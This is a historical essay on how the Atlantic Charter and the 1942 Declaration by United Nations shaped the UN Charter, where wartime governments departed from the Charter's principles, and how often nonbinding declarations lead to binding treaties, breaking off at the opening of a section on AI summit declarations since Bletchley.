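Shared wording is easy to find but proves little by itself. Drafters often borrow a familiar phrase to lend authority to something they already want, and the draft protocol of 1943 shows that a plan can keep a phrase intact and still fail. The UN Charter's closest predecessor is the Moscow Declaration. "Sovereign equality" appeared in Pasvolsky's August draft, then in the Moscow text, and finally in Article 2. The aim of achieving peace with the least "diversion" of resources to armaments also passed from that draft through the Moscow text into Article 26. Neither phrase is in the Atlantic Charter or the 1942 Declaration.

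Trusteeship is better evidence that the declarations' wording influenced the planners. The five powers disagreed about much else at the conference and needed a formula on colonies that all of them could accept. Britain and the United States had written this one, and the other three had endorsed it in 1941 or by signing the Declaration, so any of them would have found it awkward to reject. This explanation is only plausible, because Stassen's report records the bargain but not the reasoning behind it.

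The declarations had legal effect only where a later treaty gave it to them. Britain's duty to discuss trade came from the lend-lease agreement, and Poland's right to original membership came from the UN Charter. Without those treaties' references to the declarations, nobody could have claimed either. Article 3 of the Charter used the Declaration to determine who had a right to original membership, and its list of signatures was much harder to dispute than a phrase such as "peace-loving".

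The eleven adherences are the best evidence that governments changed their behaviour, but the incentive came from the San Francisco conference and the Yalta deadline. The timing leaves little doubt that these governments wanted seats at the conference. The leaders at Yalta could have required only a declaration of war, which was all their protocol literally required, and the same countries would probably have complied.

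Article VII is weak evidence for a similar reason. The Roosevelt administration had wanted to end trade discrimination long before the Charter, and Churchill had kept that demand out of the Charter's text. American officials had enough leverage to get trade talks without citing the Charter, although citing it probably made the clause easier to defend in Britain.

A broader objection is that governments would have created much the same bodies without either declaration, because planning for the peace began before August 1941 and the practical problems would have arisen anyway. *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State* (Pasvolsky, 1943) gives this view a good deal of support. In this memorandum of 9 August, Pasvolsky listed work that the United States could not avoid sharing with its allies, including surrender terms, occupation, relief, refugees and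 the regulation of armaments. Each task, he wrote, needed "some form of international arrangement". Washington had already started separate negotiations on relief, food and money. He argued for a single agency because this piecemeal method was becoming cumbersome and other governments resented American dominance of it. He also wanted to test whether Moscow would take part.

Much of the UN's structure also came from older models. The jurists who drafted the new court's statute worked through the statute of the League-era Permanent Court article by article. When the great powers defended their veto at San Francisco, they compared it with the voting rules of the League Council. Cadogan's first draft of the Atlantic Charter already contained the phrase "effective international organization", so the idea was available before Roosevelt and Churchill published the declaration.

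The objection is overstated, though, because the plans of 1941 were not plans for the organization of 1945. If Wertheim is right, American planners turned to a universal organization only in 1942, because they doubted the public would accept a great-power partnership. That explanation does not depend on the text of either declaration. At most, the Charter and the Declaration may have helped form the public expectations that worried the planners, but this is difficult to test.

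The objection is strongest for the specialized agencies, councils and courts, which governments would probably have built in some form, and weakest for membership. Pasvolsky feared that the "ties of association among the United Nations" would loosen as the war neared its end, and he wanted a common agency in place before they did. He could plan on that basis because a named group of states had already made the same pledges. Without that group, the sponsors would have had to agree on the founding members some other way, perhaps one by one. In the seven weeks between the invitations and the opening of the conference, they could not agree on who represented Poland.

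## Where did governments depart from the principles, and who held them to their words?

Britain excluded its colonies from the Atlantic Charter's promise of self-government less than four weeks after publishing it. In 1944 the British government said that Germany had no right to invoke the Charter's promise on territorial changes, and in February 1945 Churchill declined to say that it protected Poland or the Baltic states. Colonial politicians, members of Parliament and newspapers quoted the Charter back to him throughout the war. They won almost no concessions, though some used his refusals to their advantage at home.

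### Churchill and Roosevelt on the colonies

Clement Attlee, who had read the Charter over the radio on 14 August 1941, told West African students in London the next day that he believed its principles would apply "to all the peoples of the world". Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India and Burma, was less pleased, and wrote in his diary that Britain would probably suffer badly for "all this fluffy flapdoodle". *Free and Equal Partners in Your Commonwealth*, Reeves's study of colonial politicians who took the Charter to London, quotes both men.

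On 9 September a member of the Commons asked Churchill to extend the third point to India. Churchill told him to wait for a general statement later that day (Hansard, 1941). In that statement, which UK Parliament records give in full, he said that he and Roosevelt had been thinking "primarily" of European nations under "the Nazi yoke". He called self-government for peoples who owed allegiance to the British Crown "quite a separate problem" and said Britain had already dealt with it in declarations such as its 1940 pledge to help India towards "free and equal partnership" in the Commonwealth. He described these declarations as "complete in themselves" and "entirely in harmony" with the ideals behind the Charter.

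His argument fits only half of the third point. The wish to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force suits Norway or the Netherlands. But Roosevelt and Churchill also declared their respect for the right of "all peoples" to choose their form of government, and they put no limit on it. Churchill himself applied the principle outside Europe later in the same speech, when he promised that the Syrians, then under French rule, would assume "their independent sovereign rights" at the earliest possible moment. He did not cite the Charter for this, and he expected France to keep a privileged position in Syria, but he still promised the Syrians much more than he offered India.

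The statement became the government's standard answer. Two days later the Labour member Reginald Sorensen told Amery that it had caused "very great dismay" (Hansard). In October Sorensen asked about Sir Sikander Hyat-Khan, the premier of the Punjab, who had said publicly that the statement embarrassed him, and Amery repeated Churchill's position (Hansard). When another member asked in November 1942 whether the Charter applied to the colonies, Oliver Stanley, the new Colonial Secretary, again cited the speech of 9 September (Hansard, 1942). By June 1943 Stanley had "no statement to make" (Hansard, 1943).

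Roosevelt took a wider view in public. In a radio address on 23 February 1942 he said that the Charter applied "to the whole world", not only to countries bordering the Atlantic. Reeves describes this as a response to anticolonial agitation in the United States and finds that Roosevelt did not press Britain to act on it. Roosevelt grew more cautious as he faced compromises with Britain and the Soviet Union, and as it became clear that the American military wanted to keep Pacific islands captured from Japan. *The President and the Mahatma*, an article on American policy towards Gandhi, argues more harshly that Roosevelt's administration gained so much goodwill in the colonies from such statements that it was content to leave them "lofty and vague".

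Churchill had warned in September against one-sided interpretations, but he and Roosevelt had now published different readings of the Charter's third point. No court or committee existed to choose between the two readings.

### What colonial politicians asked for

U Saw, the premier of Burma, was the first to invoke the Charter to Churchill in person. He came to London in October 1941 to ask for a guarantee that Burma would become a self-governing dominion after the war. Churchill told him that the Charter was "an unilateral declaration" which Britain must be free to interpret, although it was a joint statement. Saw then printed a pamphlet that applied the restoration clause, which Churchill had written, to Burma. He argued that Burma had been an independent kingdom until Britain took it by force in the 1880s, so a literal reading would entitle the Burmese to have the kingdom back. He presented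 the request for dominion status as a concession by the Burmese.

Saw left with a letter repeating an earlier promise to discuss Burma's future after the war. He also failed in Washington, where British officials had asked Roosevelt to echo Churchill's interpretation. At the end of November he telegraphed Roosevelt asking for a new joint statement that the Charter applied to all peoples "without exception". The State Department advised against replying. In January 1942 the British arrested Saw for contacts with Japanese officials and held him in Uganda for the rest of the war. Reeves thinks the failure of Saw's mission must have contributed to his approach to the Japanese, although Saw denied conspiring with them and had dealt with Japan before.

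Most Indian parties rejected a British offer brought by the minister Sir Stafford Cripps, which he later described to American listeners as "complete liberty the moment the war was over" (broadcast reproduced in The National Archives' *Cripps, Nehru and Gandhi*). Gandhi wanted the British to give up their rule immediately. To make his proposal "foolproof", he conceded in a letter to Roosevelt on 1 July 1942 that Allied troops could stay in India at their own expense, under a treaty with a free Indian government, to keep out the Japanese and defend China (Gandhi 1942, *To Franklin D. Roosevelt*).

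In his 1942 letter to Roosevelt, Gandhi wrote that the Allied declaration that they were fighting for individual freedom and democracy "sounds hollow" while Britain exploited India and Africa and while "America has the Negro problem in her own home". He did not name the Atlantic Charter. He asked for Roosevelt's "active sympathy". Roosevelt replied on 1 August (Gandhi and Roosevelt, 1942, *Letter from M. K. Gandhi to President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Reply*, US National Archives) but did not take up Gandhi's proposal. The British arrested Gandhi eight days later, after the Indian National Congress had called on them to leave India.

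In November 1941 the *West African Pilot*, edited by the Nigerian Nnamdi Azikiwe, telegraphed Churchill through the governor of Nigeria to ask how the Charter applied to "coloured races" in the colonies. The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre lists the message. Azikiwe printed the telegram across his front page, but the Colonial Office never answered it.

Azikiwe got a better platform in August 1943, when the British Council brought eight West African editors to Britain on a goodwill tour. He had prepared a memorandum, "The Atlantic Charter and British West Africa", which based its claims on the Charter's third point. It asked for internal self-government within ten years and complete self-government within fifteen, and described a separation of powers and a list of citizens' rights. Coates (2025), in *The 1943 West African Editors' Press Delegation to the United Kingdom*, finds that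 Azikiwe and his associates had worked out the ideas over the previous year and that he only briefed the other editors on the ship, so the memorandum was not their joint manifesto. Six of the eight signed it, one with nineteen reservations.

The Colonial Office sent no reply. In an internal note, one official called the memorandum "clap-trap", and another doubted that more than a small proportion of West Africans could understand it. A third conceded that it probably represented the general aspirations of educated Africans. Stanley came to regard Azikiwe as "the biggest danger of the lot". Nigeria became independent in 1960, two years later than the memorandum had proposed, and Azikiwe soon became its first Nigerian governor-general and later its president.

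In South Africa the African National Congress (ANC) went through the Charter point by point. Its president, A. B. Xuma, convened an all-African committee, and the ANC's annual conference adopted the result, "Africans' Claims", on 16 December 1943. The committee found that the Charter used "nations", "states", "peoples" and "men" rather loosely, and decided that these words included Africans, whatever the drafters had meant. The text, in the ANC's *From retirement to parliament* (1943), also cites the 1942 Declaration's phrase "in their own lands as well as in other lands".

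Some of the committee's comments were specific enough to embarrass a foreign ministry:

- Under the first point, on territorial gains, it opposed the transfer of Bechuanaland, Basutoland and Swaziland from Britain to South Africa, and asked for the independence of Italy's African colonies.
- Under the second, it wanted the indigenous inhabitants consulted before anyone regrouped African territories, as the South African prime minister, Jan Smuts, had suggested.
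- It called Africa the "acid test" of the third point. Where a European minority had entrenched itself in power, as in South Africa, the demand was for full citizenship.
- It distrusted the fourth point, because equal access to raw materials might mean more foreign exploitation of African resources.

A bill of rights accompanied these comments. In the preface, Xuma wrote that African leaders were "not so foolish" as to expect the government to grant their claims simply because they asked, and he called the document a challenge to Africans to organize. Smuts had endorsed the Charter more than once, and the ANC expected him to represent South Africa at the peace conference, but he refused to discuss the Charter's interpretation. Black South Africans did not vote in a national election on equal terms until 1994.

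### Poland and the Baltic states

The Soviet Union wanted its allies to recognize its frontiers of June 1941, which included eastern Poland and the three Baltic states. This aim was hard to reconcile with the Charter's second point, on territorial changes, although the Soviet ambassador's reservation of September 1941 had left room for such claims.

Churchill seems at first to have treated the Charter as an obstacle to an agreement on the Soviet Union's postwar frontiers. On 30 December 1941 the Australian prime minister, John Curtin, complained to him that there was "no occasion to quote Atlantic Charter" in the matter. Curtin thought that the Allies could adjust frontiers without infringing the Charter if they respected the wishes of the inhabitants "so far as practicable" (Curtin, 1941, *Mr John Curtin, Prime Minister, to Mr Winston Churchill, U.K. Prime Minister*). Churchill then changed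 his position, and in a message that reached Stalin on 12 March 1942 he reported that he had urged Roosevelt to approve a British agreement with Moscow on the frontiers (Churchill, 1942).

The reason was military. In *Mr S. M. Bruce, High Commissioner in the United Kingdom*, Bruce (1942) described telling Eden that month that it was vital to keep the Soviet Union in the war, and that the danger would come if it was hard pressed and dissatisfied with its allies. Australia's foreign minister soon found the legal difficulty manageable too. In *Dr H. V. Evatt, Minister for External Affairs, to Mr John Curtin*, Evatt (1942) saw "much to be said" for the view that there was no conflict with the Charter, and judged Roosevelt "more non-committal than opposed". In the end, the treaty that Britain and the Soviet Union signed in May 1942 did not recognize the frontiers. The Charter may have helped delay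 the concession by giving American officials a respectable reason to object, but it did not prevent it.

The Soviet government also learned to use the Charter. *Russia to keep Polish border as set in 1939* (Parris, 1943), a United Press report of 2 March 1943, described a Soviet declaration that accused the Polish government in exile of imperialism and of violating the Charter because it wanted its prewar frontier back. The accusation had some basis, since much of the population east of the new line was Ukrainian or Belarusian, but the Soviet claim to know what these people wanted rested on votes held in 1939 under military occupation.

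Churchill accepted the substance of the Soviet claim to eastern Poland in the Commons on 22 February 1944. He said that Britain had never guaranteed any particular Polish frontier, and that its own view in 1919 had been the Curzon line, which ran far to the west of Poland's later eastern border (Hansard, 1944). He could not feel that the Soviet demand went "beyond the limits of what is reasonable or just". He and Stalin had agreed that Poland should have German land in compensation. British Poles' *How Churchill agreed to Stalin's territorial demands to change Polish borders* describes the speech as a de facto acceptance of the annexation of almost half the country. That fairly describes its effect, though Churchill said he still preferred to leave formal settlements until the end of the war.

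The Spectator's *Holes in the Charter* (1944) came out ten days later. In 1941 the magazine had expected the Soviet Union to give up its Polish gains, but it now admitted that Britain could not stop the annexation. The article offered a defence for Moscow, that the Soviet government had not accepted the Charter retrospectively, but then pointed out that German troops had held the territories when the Soviet government accepted the Charter. It asked whether the Charter was a set of agreed principles or "simply a serviceable document" for governments to interpret as they liked.

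In the Declaration on Liberated Europe, issued at Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin promised to help liberated peoples create democratic institutions "of their own choice" and called this "a principle of the Atlantic Charter" (quoted in Center Austria's *From the Yalta Declaration of Liberated Europe*). They also reaffirmed their faith in the Charter and their pledge in the Declaration by United Nations.

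The procedure was much weaker than the principle. According to the extract published by McGraw Hill, the three governments would "immediately consult together" on joint measures when, in their opinion, conditions in a country made action necessary. Because all three had to hold that opinion, a Soviet government that saw nothing wrong in Poland or Romania could refuse to consult, and nobody had to accept the outcome of any consultations that did take place. At the same conference, the three leaders agreed, without asking the inhabitants, that Poland's eastern frontier should broadly follow the Curzon line.

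Ten days after the conference ended, the Conservative MP Maurice Petherick asked Churchill whether the Charter's second point applied to Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. Churchill's whole reply was "The Atlantic Charter is a guide, and not a rule" (Hansard, 1945). In September 1941 he had told the House of Commons that the Charter's principles "guide and govern" British and American policy.

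The United States never recognized the annexation of the Baltic states. It announced this policy in July 1940, a year before the Charter, so the policy is poor evidence that the Charter changed anything.

### Germany in 1944

On 17 February 1944 a member asked Eden whether the Charter's second point applied to enemy countries. "No, Sir", he answered, according to Hansard. Churchill gave the reasons five days later, in the speech that dealt with Poland. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, so they would owe the Germans nothing under "any pact or obligation" when the fighting stopped, though he said they would be bound "by our own consciences to civilisation". The Charter would not apply to Germany "as a matter of right", nor would it prevent the transfer of German territory. After 1918, Germans had complained that they laid down their arms because of Wilson's Fourteen Points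 and then received a different peace, and Churchill did not want to give them the same argument again.

This was sound as a legal argument. Germany was not a party to the Charter, and nobody had offered it the eight points in return for surrender. But the Charter gave Norway and Poland no legal rights either, so Germany's lack of them could not explain why Britain would apply the principle to one country and not to another. The wording was also awkward for Britain, because the second point has no exception for enemies and the fourth expressly offers access to trade to "victor or vanquished". Roosevelt had wanted that passage partly to reassure the German and Italian peoples, and Britain had dropped leaflets over Germany that cited the Charter as a guarantee against economic discrimination.

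The Spectator accepted that a country which surrendered unconditionally could claim nothing as a right. It then asked what standard the Allies would follow in dealing with Germany, if not the principles they had chosen to announce. It was prepared to see Poland take East Prussia, since leaving it in German hands might cause more trouble, but doubted that Poland could absorb large German populations further west.

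Seventy members of the Commons signed a motion regretting the government's statements, which they said had brought the Charter into disrepute and were likely to prolong the war by driving enemy peoples to support their leaders. On 16 March the motion's sponsor, Rhys Davies, asked for a debate. Hansard records that Churchill offered one only if the signatories would treat the motion as a vote of censure. The signatories were in a weak position. A Labour colleague said that many on his own benches were hostile to the motion, and the Liberal Geoffrey Mander said that some of its leading supporters had opposed the war from the beginning. Mander had tabled an amendment to apply the Charter's principles universally except where this would leave Germany able to attack again. Petherick, by contrast, wanted a debate because he thought the Charter was dangerous to the Allies where it was not platitudinous,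 so he may not have been defending it when he asked about the Baltic states a year later.

Churchill did not repudiate the Charter under this pressure. According to Hansard, he said on 22 March that it stood as a declaration of the "spirit and purpose" in which the Allies were fighting, and that it implied "no pact or bargain with our enemies". He added that the principal Allies would have to consult again about its meaning as the war went on. Hansard also records that in April a junior minister denied that taking enemy territory without the inhabitants' consent would violate the Charter.

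### Did the principles bind anyone strong?

On the wartime evidence, the principles hardly constrained the governments that declared them. The exceptions closely followed the distribution of power. Britain exempted the territories it ruled, the Soviet Union kept the land its army was about to retake, and the Allies together exempted the enemy they expected to defeat. Britain and the United States did support the restoration of Norway, the Netherlands and the other occupied states in western Europe, but this suited them anyway. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the British-Soviet treaty of 1942, for which Stalin dropped his demand for a frontier clause, though his army made the clause unnecessary two years later.

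There is still some truth in the view that universal wording gave outsiders a standard that its authors could not take back. Churchill had strong reasons to retract the third point, or at least to amend it to read "all peoples of Europe", but he never did. His ministers told Parliament that colonial policy was already in harmony with the Charter, rather than that the Charter was irrelevant to the colonies. They thereby conceded that policy ought to be in harmony with it and invited the question of whether it was. The three leaders at Yalta chose to invoke the Charter when they could have left it out.

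It is hard to show that this affected the outcome. Stanley committed Britain to eventual colonial self-government in July 1943, a month before Azikiwe reached London, and his announcement surprised even his own staff. American criticism based on the Charter had been pushing the Colonial Office to define what it meant by self-government. But officials had begun reviewing policy in West Africa before the war, and they had practical reasons to find allies among educated Africans.

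Reeves, who has studied the delegations to London most closely, does not think the Charter inspired them. Saw and Azikiwe had been politicians for years and took up the text because it was useful. He attributes what progress decolonization made during and after the war to anticolonial movements and changes in the international system, not to British or American leaders keeping their word. Other historians he cites differ in emphasis. Andreas Eckert credits the controversy over the Charter with opening discussion of universal rights, while Samuel Moyn and Brian Simpson are more sceptical about its contribution to human rights. Elizabeth Borgwardt is more favourable, and notes that Nelson Mandela recalled the Charter in his memoirs as a statement of individual rights that applied regardless of race.

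Reeves also speculates that Britain might have preserved some influence in Burma if it had accepted Saw's 1941 request for a place in the Commonwealth. By 1946, when the British brought him back as a possible counterweight to younger nationalists, those nationalists regarded his old demand as the bare minimum, and Burma later left the Commonwealth. Reeves's speculation is impossible to test, particularly because the Japanese occupation changed Burmese politics so much between 1941 and 1946.

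Comparing the colonies with the Baltic states suggests that the Charter's wording had little effect by itself. Nigerians and Estonians could quote the same sentence about the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Nigeria had a growing nationalist movement and faced an imperial power weakened by the war, and it became independent within seventeen years of Azikiwe's memorandum. Estonia faced a Soviet army that had just won the war in eastern Europe, and it did not regain independence until 1991.

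## How often do nonbinding declarations lead to binding institutions?

Nobody has a reliable figure. The closest is a count of 149 informal intergovernmental bodies, 15 of which had acquired a treaty by 2017. It leaves out declarations that never led to regular meetings, which probably include most of the failures. One UN declaration became a treaty in three years, another took eighteen, and a third has remained nonbinding for more than thirty.

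### Why one success proves little

The Atlantic Charter is famous partly because the UN organization followed it. Otherwise it might be a minor detail in histories of the war, and nobody would cite it as a precedent. Suppose governments issue 100 declarations and 10 lead to treaties. If people remember all 10 successes but only 2 of the 90 failures, the success rate among the cases they remember would be about 83%, while the true rate would be 10%.

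Research on international institutions has the same weakness. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) argue in *International Nonregimes* that most comparative work covers only successful treaties and so has no control group. This makes it easy to mistake a common circumstance for a cause of treaties. Networks of scientists, for example, often get credit for environmental treaties, but scientists were just as active on the issue of coral reefs, where no treaty followed.

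The same article describes announcements that few people now remember. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts in American tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev then announced Soviet cuts. They chose parallel announcements over a treaty because they were in a hurry. Neither side disclosed its stockpiles or accepted a legal duty, and by 2007 no treaty had followed. Trade ministers named competition policy as an important subject for negotiation in 1996 and again in 2001, and postponed it both times.

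Failures are also hard to count, because many declarations were never meant to lead to binding institutions. Two databases of American practice alone contain more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements, including joint statements and communiqués. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest counting the absence of a treaty as a failure only where governments could all have gained from one and another factor favoured it, such as public pressure or the leading power's support. Any success rate for declarations would need a similar rule and would depend heavily on which rule the researcher chose.

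### Four declarations compared

The first three declarations in the table are well-known successes. The fourth is one that many people expected to succeed.

| Declaration | Parties | What followed | Time | Main influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 10 December 1948 | 48 states in favour, 8 abstaining | two covenants, adopted 16 December 1966 | 18 years | Cold War thaw, newly independent states |
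| Outer space principles, 13 December 1963 | UN General Assembly, unanimous | Outer Space Treaty, approved 19 December 1966, signed 1967 | 3 years | American and Soviet agreement |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1 August 1975 | 35 states | permanent secretariat from 1990, but no founding treaty | 15 years | end of the Cold War |
| Forest Principles, June 1992 | governments at the Rio conference | a UN forum in 2000 and another nonbinding text in 2007 | no treaty after 34 years | opposition from the United States, Brazil and others |

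The UN planned the human rights declaration as the first of three parts, with a convention and measures of implementation to follow, according to the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. Many smaller countries wanted the declaration to be legally binding from the start, but the United States and others argued that insisting on this would delay agreement for years. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting commission, was nonetheless disappointed in July 1948 that only the declaration was nearly ready. An article by the United Nations (2024) quotes her fear that it "might be just pious hopes". South Africa, Saudi Arabia and members of the Soviet bloc were among the countries that abstained from the vote on the declaration, according to openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*.

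The UN intended to move quickly to a treaty, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*, a handbook for the official bodies that monitor rights in their own countries. But the United States would not treat housing, health care and education as enforceable rights, and the Soviet Union took roughly the same position on civil liberties. By 1952 a General Assembly committee had proposed two separate treaties.

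OpenGlobalRights' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (2026) attributes the breakthrough to several changes in the early 1960s. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both superpowers a reason to reduce tensions. More than 40 former colonies had joined the UN by 1964, and they led the campaign for a convention against racial discrimination, which the General Assembly passed by 106 votes to none in 1965. Governments also had domestic motives, including the American civil rights movement and the Soviet wish for a more codified legal system. These explanations are plausible, but the changes came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered most. Even then, the covenants bound nobody until they came into force in 1976, after enough states had ratified them.

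The space principles became a treaty much faster. The Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration in June 1962, and the text that the General Assembly adopted the next year included most of its provisions. The UN's outer space committee then turned to liability for accidents and to astronauts in distress, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. In December 1965 the Assembly asked the committee to consider a treaty on the general principles. Both superpowers submitted drafts in June 1966, and the Assembly approved a text that December.

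Most of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty repeated principles that governments had agreed in a nonbinding UN declaration in 1963. The main addition was Article IV, on weapons, though a separate 1963 resolution had already called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Only two countries had large space programmes, so once they agreed, few obstacles to a treaty remained. Newly independent states had limited influence on the text.

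The Helsinki Final Act came out of a bargain between East and West. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2016) says that a political accord let Western governments avoid formally recognizing the status quo in Europe and opened the way to talks on conventional forces, in which the Soviet side had superior numbers. The Final Act also guaranteed further negotiations, and for the next fifteen years the participants met to add commitments and review how well they were keeping the old ones. CVCE's *The CSCE/the OSCE*, a history from a research centre on European integration, says that the text gave Eastern dissidents an effective means of protest. Colonial politicians had used the Atlantic Charter in much the same way. The history also says that the Final Act made a key contribution to the fall of the Communist regimes, which is harder to establish because those regimes also had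 failing economies and had lost the backing of the Soviet army.

According to Perrin de Brichambaut's *The Charter of Paris in Perspective* (2025), the Soviet Union initiated the negotiations that led to the Charter in 1990. The Paris summit created a secretariat, a conflict prevention centre and an office for free elections. The UK Government's *The CSCE and the OSCE* (2015) calls these bodies "initially tiny", but they grew quickly, and the conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). CVCE's *Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe* classifies both the Helsinki Final Act and the Charter of Paris as political commitments. The Final Act therefore led to a permanent institution, but not one founded on a treaty.

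Industrialized countries tried to start negotiations on a forest treaty before the 1992 Rio conference, but developing countries saw a convention as a means of interfering with their sovereignty. The governments settled instead for a text that disclaims legal force in its title, the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992). Many people expected a binding agreement to follow relatively quickly, according to an account published by Tudor Rose. But in 1997 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reported that delegates could not agree on whether to begin negotiating one.

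Governments set up the UN Forum on Forests in 2000 and adopted a new text in 2007. The current version, the United Nations' *UN Forest Instrument* (2018), still describes itself as "voluntary and non-legally binding". At the forum's twenty-first session in May 2026, its secretariat told delegates that the world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years and that progress was too slow to meet the goals for 2030, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026).

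In 2007, Dimitrov and colleagues listed many obstacles to a forest treaty. The United States and Brazil led the opposition, logging and farming interests were strong, and countries with large forests would have carried most of the burden. The researchers particularly emphasized the lack of reliable evidence that deforestation in one country harms others. Even diplomats from Canada, which wanted a treaty, acknowledged that national policies could deal with the problem effectively. Governments have since brought forests into the climate agreements.

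If success means creating a standing body rather than a treaty, the Forest Principles did better than the Helsinki Final Act, because the UN forest forum had a secretariat within nine years. But the forum's founders explicitly denied it a mandate to make policy, while the Helsinki participants agreed on procedures for formally raising human rights violations and disputes between governments.

### The nearest thing to a rate

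Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, counted informal intergovernmental organizations. They define these as groups of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly, without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. The G20 is an example. The two researchers searched a yearbook of international organizations, checked other lists and asked experts. They found 149 such groups created since 1815 and recorded what had become of them by 2017:

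- 94 were still informal.
- 21 had added a permanent secretariat.
- 4 had adopted a treaty.
- 11 had done both.
- 19 had ended without a replacement.

Thirty-six groups, or 24 per cent, had become more formal, but only 15, or 10 per cent, had a treaty. The eleven groups that acquired both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average. This average is misleading because the Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, which alone adds about eleven years.

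These figures could understate how many groups will eventually adopt treaties, because those that remained informal were on average only 19 years old. For declarations in general, though, the figures are probably too high, because the data include a declaration only if governments kept meeting afterwards. Vabulas and Snidal also acknowledge that their search may favour well-established groups that leave records. Some of their classifications are debatable too. Vabulas and Snidal count the Helsinki conference among the eleven groups with both a treaty and a secretariat, although its two main founding texts were political commitments. Without it, the share with a treaty falls to about 9 per cent.

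The count also casts doubt on the idea that an informal arrangement is normally a step towards a formal one. Only 13 per cent of the informal groups had died out, compared with 34 per cent of 528 formal organizations in another study, though the informal groups are generally younger. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which uses a different dataset, finds that organizations founded on nonbinding instruments make up a third of those now operating. Many governments evidently like informal arrangements as they are. Members of the International Coral Reef Initiative, for example, have occasionally discussed making it more formal and have unanimously preferred not to.

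Whether governments keep nonbinding promises is a separate question, and the evidence on it is limited. Shelton (2000) led a study across four areas of international law, published as *Commitment and Compliance*. The study's leaders expected compliance to depend partly on the institutional setting and on how specific the promise was. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes empirical comparisons of binding and nonbinding commitments as generally equivocal.

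*Soft law, solid implementation* examined recommendations by the Arctic Council, a forum of Arctic states, and found that Norway had carried out several of them. Precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups made some difference. Compliance depended most on whether the problem was politically easy to solve, so it may reflect the nature of the problem more than the text of the recommendation.

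Studies can also easily credit the wrong agreement. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compared changes in emissions between countries under different rules. It found that a European Union directive had caused reductions that appeared to come from an overlapping agreement, the UN's Sofia Protocol on air pollution. The protocol is a treaty, which the researchers call "soft" because its enforcement was weak, so the result doesn't measure the effect of nonbinding texts. But a study of declarations could easily make the same mistake.

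### Can a declaration delay a treaty?

A nonbinding text may make a treaty less likely by letting governments say they have already acted. Radoslav Dimitrov, the lead researcher on *International Nonregimes*, makes this argument in the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). He says states use "empty" institutions such as the forest forum as an excuse for doing nothing more.

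Dimitrov had attended the forum's sessions. In the 2007 article, he and his colleagues report that the American delegation tried to present the forum as a success to weaken the case for a treaty, while proposing to delete references to finance, targets, timetables and monitoring. Canada, France, Norway and Russia wanted a treaty, but they also helped make the forum weak, because its failure would show that a treaty was necessary. Both sides apparently believed that a successful nonbinding body would reduce the pressure for a binding one.

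They may have been right, but the forest case does not prove it. The Principles could have delayed a treaty only if governments would otherwise have agreed to one, and the opponents had blocked negotiations before the Principles existed. The human rights case is also uncertain. Without the declaration, the countries that wanted a binding text in 1948 might have kept up more pressure, but the American and Soviet governments would still have disagreed about social and economic rights.

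K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) argues that nonbinding texts are quicker to adopt and attract more participants. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce air pollution across borders and limit fisheries subsidies, and found that governments agreed on ambitious standards more easily in nonbinding settings. The greater flexibility of nonbinding instruments mattered more than avoiding ratification or a lack of concern about the cost of compliance.

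The space principles are the best evidence for this reply, since governments had settled most of the treaty's content before they began to negotiate it. The strongest evidence against it comes from forest diplomacy, where governments still disagree about whether they want a treaty, despite decades of meetings and detailed data on deforestation. A nonbinding text probably speeds up a treaty when governments agree on the substance and are only hesitating over legal form. When they disagree on the substance, it is more likely to give opponents an alternative to point to.

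### Which conditions recur?

Support from the most powerful states is the clearest difference between the cases. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the covenants, the space treaty and the new bodies of 1990, while the United States opposed a forest treaty. But this explanation is nearly circular, because accepting an agreement is itself a form of support. It helps with prediction only if the support is visible beforehand, as it was for space by 1963. In 1948 nobody could have known that the superpowers would accept the covenants in 1966, and in 1975 hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to propose the changes of 1990.

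All three successes also had a continuing forum where governments could return to the subject. The forest negotiations had one too, so a forum may be necessary but is not enough. Outside events mattered a great deal for human rights and Helsinki, as war did between 1941 and 1945, but the space treaty needed no comparable upheaval. Harm across borders seems a less reliable condition for success. Its apparent absence weakened the case for a forest treaty, but governments adopted the human rights covenants even though these deal mainly with how states treat people within their own borders.

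Four cases are too few to separate this many explanations, particularly when they are well known because of how they turned out. They are also not fully independent, since the General Assembly adopted the covenants and approved the space treaty within three days of each other in December 1966, during a thaw between the two superpowers. The pattern also has exceptions outside the four cases. For example, in 1997 governments concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China.

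## What have the AI declarations since Bletchley promised and produced?

The AI summits that began in November 2023 have produced nonbinding declarations, a regular scientific report and a network of national testing institutes, but no treaty or permanent organization. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. A smaller group that signed a declaration in Paris seven weeks later was more cautious. Governments have also created AI bodies and a treaty outside the summits, through the Council of Europe, the UN General Assembly and a Chinese initiative.

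### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

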